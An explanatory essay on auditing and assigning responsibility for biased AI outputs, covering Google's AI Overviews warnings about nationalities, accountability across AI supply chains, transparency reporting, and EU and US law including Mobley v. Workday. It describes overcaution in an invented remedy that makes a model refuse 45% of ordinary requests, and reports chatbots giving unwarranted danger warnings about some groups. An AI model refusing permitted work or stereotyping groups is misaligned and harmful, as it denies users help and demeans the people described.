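| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| "A football player" | A range of people across repeated requests |
| "A Black teacher" or "a white veterinarian" | The person requested, with no difference in refusals |
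| "A German soldier in 1943" | People who fit the historical setting |

The test needn't have been large. Even if only one historical picture in 20 had been wrong, Google would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one error in 59 pictures (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). The faulty system would have passed a test that used only the first kind of request.

### How to check a remedy

An auditor should write down what counts as success before the developer applies the remedy, then compare the old and new versions of the complete product.

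1. **Rerun the original test.** The auditor uses the same prompts, settings and number of repetitions, then adds new wordings in case the developer has corrected only the published prompts. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) makes 54 versions of each prompt by combining three wordings of each of three parts with different orders. If both the original and the new wordings improve, the remedy probably isn't limited to a few phrases.
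2. **Test untouched groups and languages.** A remedy for English answers about Algerians also needs testing on Haitians and Roma people, and in French and Arabic. The results have to stay separate, because errors can cancel. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe two equally large groups in which 80% and 20% prefer an option. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall average of 50% perfectly.
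3. **Measure accuracy and refusals.** The auditor gives both versions factual questions and ordinary requests about every group, and counts correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Small changes need large samples. Detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 4% takes roughly 1,100 independent prompts per version for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% threshold.

The invented results below show why all three steps matter.

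| Measure | Before | Remedy 1 | Remedy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted warnings about group A | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Unwarranted warnings about group B | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Unwarranted warnings about group C, absent from the original test | 28% | 28% | 0% |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | 2% | 2% | 45% |

Both remedies close the gap between groups A and B. However, the first does not change outcomes for group C, and the second works by making the model refuse almost half of what people ask.

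The check on Google's answers about being alone with someone also needs to include requests that do describe a threat. A user who writes "I'm alone with an Algerian who is threatening me", or the same about a Briton, should still get the emergency number.

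## Tracing a biased output to those who caused it

A biased answer reported by an auditor will stay uncorrected unless someone has to respond. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face sanctions. A court, a regulator or a journalist can be a forum, though a journalist has much less power.

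Anyone who applies this definition has to decide who is accountable, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. For example, a firm that sells tenant-screening software might have to explain to a housing regulator, after a complaint, why its tool rejects applicants who write in Nigerian Pidgin.

Accountability differs from blame. On the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting wrongly. But Cooper and colleagues note that a forum may also hold people accountable for a harm they did not directly cause, because they can pay for it, can explain it or hold a senior position. The housing regulator can therefore demand an answer from the software firm before anyone knows which part of the tool went wrong.

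### How accountability gets lost

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. She later revisited them for machine learning with Cooper and other co-authors.

The first is the problem of "many hands". Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Several people and organisations contributed to the failures, so it was hard to hold any one of them responsible. Machine learning involves even more people. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists product designers, managers, software engineers, researchers and data scientists, who work on different parts of a process that keeps changing.

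Developers can also dismiss a fault as a bug, on the grounds that all software has bugs. This excuse is easier to make with machine learning, because everyone expects a model to be wrong some of the time. But if the errors keep falling on the same groups, the developer has to explain why, and saying that every model makes mistakes doesn't explain it.

Another barrier is blaming the computer. Saying "the algorithm rejected you" leaves out the people who chose the algorithm and decided what it should do. Regulators cannot fine a chatbot, and although a chatbot can write a plausible explanation of its answer, that explanation is not a record of how the answer came about.

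Nissenbaum called the last barrier ownership without liability. A company keeps the profits from its software while its terms of service disclaim responsibility for the results. In June 2026, however, a Munich court ruled that Google was accountable for incorrect information in AI Overviews. Google replied that the decision is not yet final, according to Android Authority.

Better records can help with the first two barriers, because people are often unsure who did what or whether an error was avoidable. They help much less with a disclaimer, because the company that wrote it already knows what it is refusing to take responsibility for.

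### The companies behind an answer

The people in Nissenbaum's problem of many hands often worked for one or two organisations, but a product built on a foundation model can involve half a dozen. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh point out that data keeps flowing between these companies while the product is in use. For example, a landlord's software may send each application it assesses to a model on another company's servers. Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see who else is in the supply chain or what they are doing.

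| Party | What it decides | What it often can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which text or images to collect and sell | How the developer filters them and what the model is for |
| Raters | Which of two answers is better | How the developer uses their choices |
| Developer | Filters, training and written principles | What happens to the people a deployer makes decisions about |
| Cloud firm | Which models to offer, and with which default safety settings | Why a customer chose its instructions |
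| Deployer | The system prompt, the documents for retrieval and the use of the output | The corpus and the raters' instructions |
| User | What to ask and whether to act on the answer | Nearly everything above |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company further along the supply chain may not learn of a risk. The supplier may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, may not know about it, or may have made a component that is harmful only when combined with someone else's.

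Engineers' views of their own jobs add to the problem. For a 2023 article on the AI supply chain, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many did not think the questions in ethics guidelines were theirs to answer, and some left those questions to people earlier or later in the chain. People who build a general-purpose component can say they don't know what it will be used for, and the people who use it can say they didn't build it.

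Earlier interviews in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had a similar result. The developers wanted to prevent harm but ultimately passed the responsibility to their users. One who worked on healthcare felt directly responsible for some users' well-being, which suggests that the attitude depends partly on how close a developer is to the people affected. Too few people were interviewed to tell how common the attitude is, but their answers show how a bias can go unchecked without anyone intending it.

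*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the outcome as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly shift blame to another. It is harder to establish how often companies do this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively few of the relationships between the companies involved.

### Why shared responsibility can still be responsibility

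*No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions, including opaque systems and responsibility spread across organisations, and says that AI accountability cannot be achieved under any of them. That is too strong, because a person's responsibility does not shrink as more people take part. If two people push a parked car into a river, each is responsible for the loss of the car, and neither is excused because the other helped.

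*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. If the developer of the model in the tenant-screening tool had found in its own tests that the model penalised Pidgin but told nobody, the developer would be responsible for withholding the result. The software firm would be responsible for selling the tool without testing it on the dialects that applicants use. The landlord, who could neither inspect the model nor test it properly, would have a smaller share of the responsibility, but would still have to reconsider an applicant who complained.

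Regulators have already divided responsibility in this way. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in a primary election. The US communications regulator fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* mentions the separate $1 million fine for Lingo Telecom, which transmitted them. That case was easier than most cases of bias because someone had planned the calls. Often nobody plans a biased answer, so a forum needs records of who decided what.

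Companies can also assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. *What's my role?* (2024), which deals with safety-critical systems, recommends defining each party's role during development. It cites a proposal by Thompson to give conflicting responsibilities to different bodies and to add separate oversight. For a chatbot, this could mean the team with a launch deadline does not decide whether the bias tests are good enough.

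### Who caused Google's answers?

The August 2026 answers about being alone with someone are a useful exercise in attribution, because the coverage contains several clues but not the evidence needed to establish what caused them. The table lists the possible causes and how an auditor could test each one.

| Possible cause | Test | Who holds the evidence | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Train small models with and without the suspect text and compare them | Google | Similar answers from other companies' chatbots |
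| Post-training | Run the searches on the model before and after each stage | Google, and in part its raters | No details |
| Retrieved pages | Swap the pages for "Algerian" and "Italian", or remove them | Google, though users can save the links they see | The links beside an answer |
| System prompt | Remove the safety instructions and repeat the searches | Google | No details |
| Guardrail or other safety classifier | Check which classifiers each search triggered | Google | A statement that "alone" triggered a safety flag |
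| Chance | Repeat every search hundreds of times | Google, and outsiders to a lesser extent | Scattered screenshots and press tests |

Chance affected individual answers. In July 2026, Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search is failing kids* reported that repeating one history question produced materially different AI Overviews 43% of the time. Answers to safety searches may vary more or less than that. But chance alone would not have attached the warnings to much the same groups in different people's tests.

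The corpus is a likely contributor to that pattern. Saliou found that ChatGPT and Claude also favoured Western nationalities, although neither has Google's system prompt, safety flags or ranking of web pages. The simplest explanation is that all three companies train on large amounts of web text, though their similar post-training methods could also contribute. Training on web text does not explain why Google's search engine responded to a bare statement with emergency numbers, while ChatGPT and Claude did so only when asked a direct question.

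Google blamed a safety flag on the word "alone". That can't explain the cup of tea, but some evidence suggests that the flag triggered the emergency numbers. The warning Drecksler reported about someone from Virginia Beach continued after the warnings about nationalities had stopped. Few people stereotype Virginia Beach as dangerous, so a stereotype probably didn't cause that warning.

Retrieved pages could also have contributed. Few websites discuss being alone with a Somali, so the search engine may have fetched pages about crime or personal safety. Google (2024) described a similar failure in May 2024, after AI Overviews had recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. It explained that one answer had relied on one of the few websites that addressed the question, and that others had repeated jokes from discussion forums or got a page's meaning wrong. Common Sense Media found that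 29% of the 2,100 citations it checked in Google's AI answers still led to sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can post.

When Google blamed web pages for the answer about white and black doctors, it also pointed out that Gemini did not give that answer when used directly, according to Search Engine Roundtable. If a model gives an answer only when it is given certain pages, the pages are probably part of the cause. However, the Gemini chatbot also has its own instructions and may run a different version of the model, so the pages were not the only difference. Running the same product with and without those pages would isolate their effect.

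Islam Channel reports that the revised answer about being alone with a Muslim mentioned the controversy over AI Overviews. Text that Google had collected before August could not have mentioned it, so the reference must have come from retrieval or from something Google added. The original answer may have had a different source.

Google changed the answers within days, probably by adjusting the product rather than retraining the model. This quick fix is also poor evidence that the fault began in the product, because a company can use a new instruction to suppress an association the model learned from its training corpus.

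A repair of that kind may also be incomplete. *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (Life.ru, October 2026) reported that AI Overviews was again giving unequal advice, suggesting that users relax with a Belarusian but look for the police when with an Avar, a member of an ethnic group from the Caucasus. Life.ru receives money from Russia's digital ministry, and Russia has long been in dispute with Google, so an auditor should repeat the searches before relying on the report.

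A biased output may have needed several of these causes at once. In the invented example below, the model associates Algerians with danger, and a safety flag makes it consider whether to give a police phone number. The figures show the difference, in percentage points, between how often the phone number appears in searches about Algerians and in searches about Italians.

| | Model with the association | Model without the association |
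|---|---|---|
| Safety flag on | 30 | 0 |
| Safety flag off | 2 | 0 |

Turning off the flag removes 28 of the 30 points, and removing the association removes all 30. Google could truthfully blame the flag for the gap, and its critics could truthfully blame the corpus. The choice of explanation still matters because each implies a different repair. Turning off the flag is quick, but it takes the number away from frightened people and leaves the association in place for other products. Removing the association takes longer but helps wherever the company uses the model.

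A forum can decide who should answer for an output even when its cause is uncertain. Google was both developer and deployer, so it should answer for the output whichever layer failed. If a hospital had rented the model and written its own safety instruction, the figures in the table would matter much more, because Google and the hospital would each control one of the two causes.

The August case did lack a forum that could require Google to produce its logs or instructions. Journalists and users asked questions, and Google answered some of them. Google can also dispute outside tests without publishing better ones. It called the queries in Common Sense Media's report "ambiguous and contrived", according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). The objection may be fair, but Google has records of real searches that could show whether ordinary users get better answers.

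### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies tell the public. It scores them on 100 questions, each worth one point, about the resources behind a company's flagship model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Companies can submit a report on their practices and contest their scores. For six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected the information themselves, using AI agents to help with the search and checking the results by hand.

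| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The fall of 17 points after 2024 overstates how much companies' behaviour changed. The researchers rewrote many of the questions for 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 they also scored only companies that submitted reports. However, the scores of six companies that appeared in both editions fell by 15.5 points on average. Their losses ranged from two points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, and Google lost six. Harder questions may explain part of this, but some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

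Training data, computing power, the use of models and their economic effects were among the subjects companies disclosed least about in 2025. To trace a bias, an auditor most needs the information about data and use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score on a public bias benchmark comes from the model having seen the questions in training.

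Companies' transparency about labour is harder to compare over time. All the companies were opaque about it in 2023. Several improved their scores in 2024 by stating that they did not use human labour to create training data. The 2025 edition included labour in a larger group of 12 questions on how companies acquire data, including what instructions they give to data workers.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may want more information before signing a contract than people want before using a free chatbot. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, so the index partly measures effort. IBM's 95 is no evidence that its models treat people equally, because a company could report severe bias in its models and receive the points for doing so.

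### Datasheets and model cards

Researchers proposed standard documents for this information before the term "foundation model" existed. Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where components come with a datasheet. In theirs, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what and whom it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what uses it suits and who maintains it. Developers could have learned from a datasheet for C4 that its blocklist removed ordinary pages about gay people. Dodge and colleagues discovered this only after others had trained models on the corpus.

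Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed a companion document, the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card states what a model is for, which uses its makers did not intend and how they tested it. It should report results separately for different groups and combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure. A speech model that misrecognises 5% of words overall might still misrecognise 20% of words from older speakers of one dialect.

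Many developers now publish model cards, but they often leave parts out. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Developers completed the section on training most often and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Someone deciding whether a model is suitable for screening tenants needs the sections on limitations and evaluation.

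Even a complete model card describes the model, not the product a company builds on it. A card for Gemini would not show which web pages a search had fetched or which safety flag it had triggered. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes a broader approach by Cobbe and colleagues, called reviewability, in which a company records relevant information throughout the process, starting with the problem it wants the system to solve and the system's expected effects on people. For a search answer, these records might include the model version, the instructions, the retrieved passages and the result of each safety check. Searches can be very personal, so keeping these records raises a privacy problem, but an inspector can examine a sample in confidence.

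Cooper and colleagues regard transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Someone must also have the time and skill to read what a company discloses, the right to ask further questions and the power to impose consequences. A tenant who learns from a model card that the software makes more errors with Pidgin can't make the landlord reconsider. The card becomes useful if the tenant can take it to a body with the power to do so.

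### What fully open models add

Companies use the word "open" for different things. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba let people download the internal numbers of some models, so that anyone can run and test them, but their average score in the 2025 index was 30. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also had open flagship models, averaged 81. With a downloaded model, an auditor can remove the system prompt, control the sampling and repeat a test thousands of times without a company changing anything in between, but the download doesn't show what text the model learned from.

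Fully open models provide that as well. The Allen Institute for AI has released OLMo's training data, code and many intermediate versions. The Swiss model Apertus comes with the means to reconstruct its training data. Much of the best evidence on where bias begins comes from OLMo, because researchers could compare its versions before and after each stage of training. *OLMoTrace* (2025), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, introduced a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word, usually within seconds.

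A training passage that matches a biased output is a lead, but it doesn't prove the cause. The model might have produced the same sentence without that passage, or might have learned the stereotype from thousands of pages that share no wording with its answer. Proving the cause requires training models with and without the suspect text, which is too expensive for most auditors unless the models are small, and small models may behave differently from the large ones in commercial products.

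Releasing a model openly can also weaken the developer's control over it. Google could change its answers about Algerians for everyone within days, but a developer that has released a model for download can't make anyone use a corrected version. If a hospital builds a service on OLMo, an auditor can search the training data but still needs the hospital's instructions, retrieved documents and records of what happened to patients. The hospital would also have fewer excuses than a customer of a closed model, because it could have inspected the training data before choosing the model.

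## Establishing who is legally answerable

A court or regulator can order a company to hand over records that a journalist can only ask for. But courts and regulators can act only where a law applies, and neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law against biased AI. EU rules depend mainly on what people use a system for. In the United States, rejected job applicants rely mostly on civil rights laws that are much older than foundation models. Lawmakers postponed or rewrote several of the newer rules in 2026, so guidance written before summer 2026 is often wrong.

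### What the EU requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act has applied to "general-purpose AI models", its term for foundation models, since 2 August 2025. The developer of a new model must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators,
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do,
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, and
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

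Models released under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they are among the most capable. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rules began.

Under the European Commission's template for the public summary, developers should list their main datasets, and most should also list the largest 10% of the web domains from which they collected text. An auditor can therefore check whether a community's newspaper was a large source. The summary doesn't show how many of the newspaper's pages a quality filter removed, and a small site may be in the corpus without appearing on the list.

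The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### High-risk systems and the postponed duties

The stricter rules cover "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists software that sorts CVs as an example. The company that sells such a system, which the law calls the provider, must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer, called the deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system.

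None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026, postponed their start dates.

| Duties | Original date | Current date | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation and training summary | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | AI Office |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | National authorities |
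| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | National authorities |

The main reason was that the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026.

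Under the amendment, the AI Office generally supervises a system if the same corporate group makes both the system and the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most other providers and deployers. An unofficial guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists the Office's new powers, which include evaluating systems and imposing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

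Companies may now, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health to detect and correct bias if other data would not do. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. The change does not require most of the newly covered companies to test for bias. Companies that use the sensitive data may not share it with anyone else and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. This protects privacy, but a rejected applicant who sues a year later may find that only summary results remain.

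The other change affects companies that put a general product to a high-risk use. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs can become the provider and take on the provider's heavier duties. The original supplier must then disclose known limitations and allow testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A supplier can therefore use its terms to avoid helping, even if its model caused the problem.

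### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

American law has no equivalent list of high-risk systems. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, whether a person or software makes the decision. It covers both intentional discrimination and "disparate impact", where a practice that looks neutral excludes one group more often than another without a good enough reason.

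A common first check is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

A ratio below 0.8 usually counts as a sign of adverse impact. The invented results below show why this threshold is only a first check. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool treated both groups alike.

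| Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 of 400 (30%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | 0.70 | About 7% |
| 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 210 of 1,000 (21%) | 0.70 | Far below 0.1% |
| 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 255 of 1,000 (25.5%) | 0.85 | About 0.5% |

The first employer fails the four-fifths rule, but chance could explain its result. The third employer passes, although its gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Courts therefore consider statistical significance as well as the ratio.

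A large gap between groups isn't enough to win the case, because the applicant must also identify the practice that caused it. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally useful alternative with less impact. In age cases, the employer's defence is easier, because it only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

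Federal agencies now do little to help with such claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give disparate impact enforcement the lowest priority. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also deleted its guidance on adverse impact from AI. Applicants can still sue, because the order didn't repeal Title VII.

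### Workday and the liability of vendors

The main test of whether job applicants can sue the software company as well as the employer is a case against Workday, whose recruitment software thousands of organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed it in February 2023. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them, and that some rejections arrived within hours.

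Mobley's first complaint failed because, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court found that it did not adequately support treating Workday as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an employer's agent. Mobley added details, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their usual task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The argument depended heavily on how much the software decided automatically, so a vendor whose product only stores applications would be harder to sue.

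On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that Workday could also be directly liable under California law for its own part in screening, even of applicants in other states. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain that this liability does not depend on whether the employer is liable. Lin also allowed a claim that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling on age discrimination, according to Law360's case record, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. HR Dive reported that Workday had argued that federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact.

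These rulings let the applicants try to prove their claims, but no court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday told Reuters that it considers only job qualifications and does not make hiring decisions.

Mobley's long run of rejections is a reason to examine Workday's recruitment software, but it is weak evidence on its own and can't show what the software did. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, about one applicant in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. With a 3% chance each time, it would happen to about one in 20.

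The court must also decide whether the applicants can sue together. A federal age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, received preliminary approval in May 2025. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify wider classes. Workday opposed both the age claim and the wider classes on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which cites the filings. Workday argues that its customers choose and configure the features, that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in the age claim, and that each job needs separate examination.

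The last argument has some merit, because combining employers' data can create a gap between groups that exists at none of the employers. In this invented example, each employer advances both groups at the same rate.

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Employer 2 | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Combined | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

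The combined ratio is 0.43, far below four-fifths, only because group B applied more often to the more selective employer. The plaintiffs can avoid this error by comparing applicants for similar jobs. The same gap at many employers that used the tool would then be much stronger evidence than a gap at one.

Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any argument that a rejection shows the AI was involved, but it doesn't show how often each group of applicants was rejected. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

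### State laws in California and Colorado

Suing is slow, so some states have tried to make companies disclose information in advance. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a summary of their training datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain personal or copyrighted material, and when the data was collected. The summary must also state whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why. An auditor might learn from this that a developer used a blocklist, but not necessarily which words were on it. xAI challenged the law as a seizure of trade secrets and as compelled speech, and in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend it while the case continued.

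Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May, before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the general duty of care and requires companies to tell people about automated decision tools, explain unfavourable outcomes, and give them a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review. The state's attorney general enforces it.

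Businesses had complained that the original duty was vague and expensive. The replacement should make it easier for an applicant to learn what happened, but it gives developers less reason to look for bias before anyone complains.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that sets requirements for the language models federal agencies buy. The models must be "truth-seeking", meaning accurate and open about uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in "partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

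The White House budget office issued guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy. Agencies may also ask for details of training, system prompts and bias tests, but the guidance discourages demands for sensitive technical data such as model weights. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, proposed a standard contract clause that included the principles.

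Another order, also dated 11 December 2025, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It claimed that Colorado's original ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false answers.

Supporters of a neutrality requirement argue that a government may refuse to buy a product that distorts facts, and cite Gemini's pictures of America's founders as people of colour. Companies remain free to sell other models to everyone else. Some tests find a left-leaning slant in models, and American users of both parties perceive one, which also supports the case for the requirement. Vendors can comply largely by disclosing how they guide their models, which would help auditors of any political view.

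Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the government is using contracts to impose its own views. The order presents diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. It lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it objects to, but no comparable ideas from the right. Developers usually sell much the same model to everyone, so a change made to win a federal contract could also affect the model the public uses.

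The critics are right about the order's examples, although the neutrality rule itself applies to either side. The practical effect depends on how agencies judge compliance, and the guidance focuses on documents, which gives them less scope to demand particular answers. The rule also covers only judgments that developers build in intentionally, so a model that absorbed the same slant from its corpus could still comply, unless its answers were also inaccurate. But a deliberate correction, such as making an image generator draw nurses of both sexes, could violate the rule, because the order objects to manipulating racial or sexual representation in outputs.

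### One rejected applicant in two legal systems

Suppose a 52-year-old accountant born in Nigeria applies for a job at three in the morning and is rejected within the hour. The employer uses a vendor's software, which runs on another company's foundation model. The accountant suspects that the software gave them a low score because of their age or origin.

In California, the accountant can complain to the EEOC within 300 days or to the state's civil rights department within three years, and can then sue both the employer and the vendor. To win a disparate-impact case, the accountant has to show that the software scored the application, that it advances older or Nigerian-born applicants less often, and that it caused the gap. Even the first can be hard to show. Claims Journal reports that few people have sued over hiring software, and experts think one reason is that applicants often don't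 know an employer used it.

In Germany, which applies EU rules on equal treatment, the accountant normally has to make a written claim to the employer within two months. If the accountant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. A quick rejection in the middle of the night would probably not be enough, because it suggests automation more than discrimination.

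| Evidence | In California | In Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's own data and score | Employer or vendor, through a lawsuit; larger companies also after a privacy request | Employer, normally within a month of a data request |
| Pass rates by age and origin | Employer, through a lawsuit | No general right, but a refusal can count against the employer |
| The vendor's bias tests | Vendor, unless they are legally privileged | Regulators, once the high-risk rules apply |
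| The software's role in the decision | Employer and vendor, through a lawsuit | Employer, if the decision was automated; more widely from December 2027 |
| Sources of the model's training data | Public summary, with more through a lawsuit | Public summary |

American courts can compel far more documents, but that power has limits. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes an order of 29 May 2026 in *Mobley v. Workday*. The order let Workday keep its bias-testing data secret because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday's advertising that it tests for bias did not change this. The ruling gives vendors a reason to run their most revealing tests through lawyers, so that applicants and auditors can't see them.

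The plaintiffs also failed to get applicant data from Workday, because Workday had no right to obtain its customers' data on demand, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Workday did have to produce reports on its own workforce and on its compliance as a federal contractor. It uses the same tools in its own hiring, so these reports could show whether it knew about possible disparities. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from employers didn't include it. The accountant's lawyer should therefore ask early for birth dates, or graduation years as a substitute.

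In Germany, the accountant would begin with a request under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people extra rights over significant decisions made entirely by automation, including human review. The EU's top court ruled in December 2023, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on the score. The court added in February 2025 that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how their data led to the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court decide what to disclose.

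Pass rates are harder to get. In 2012, the same court considered the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had rejected twice without an interview. It ruled that Meister had no right to information about the successful candidate, but that the company's refusal to provide any information could count as evidence of discrimination.

From December 2027, the employer will also have to say that it used a high-risk system and, on request, explain the system's role in the decision. The accountant can complain to a national authority, which can demand the vendor's documentation. Any fine goes to the state, and the AI Act itself provides no compensation for rejected applicants. Compensation would still come from the employer under German equality law, capped at three months' salary for someone who would not have got the job anyway. Under Title VII, a successful disparate-impact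 claim can lead to back pay or a job but not damages for distress.

In both countries, the employer is the easiest party to hold liable and the developer of the foundation model is the hardest, because the developer neither made the hiring decision nor designed the screening tool. If the developer knew of a bias and hid it from the vendor, a court could still find that relevant.

### When nobody loses a job or a service

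American discrimination law covers particular areas such as employment, housing and credit, so it offers little to an Algerian who reads Google's advice to call the police but loses no job or loan as a result. A defamation claim normally requires a false statement about an identifiable person, and courts rarely accept claims made on behalf of a large group. Constitutional protection of free speech would also make demeaning answers difficult to ban.

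EU law is somewhat more open to claims without an identified victim. In 2008 the EU's top court ruled against Feryn, a Belgian company whose director had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters, although no rejected applicant had come forward. That case concerned jobs, but EU law also bans ethnic discrimination in access to goods and services. That ban does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality. The EU ban on religious discrimination covers only work, so a Muslim who objected to the answer about Muslims would need to rely on national law.

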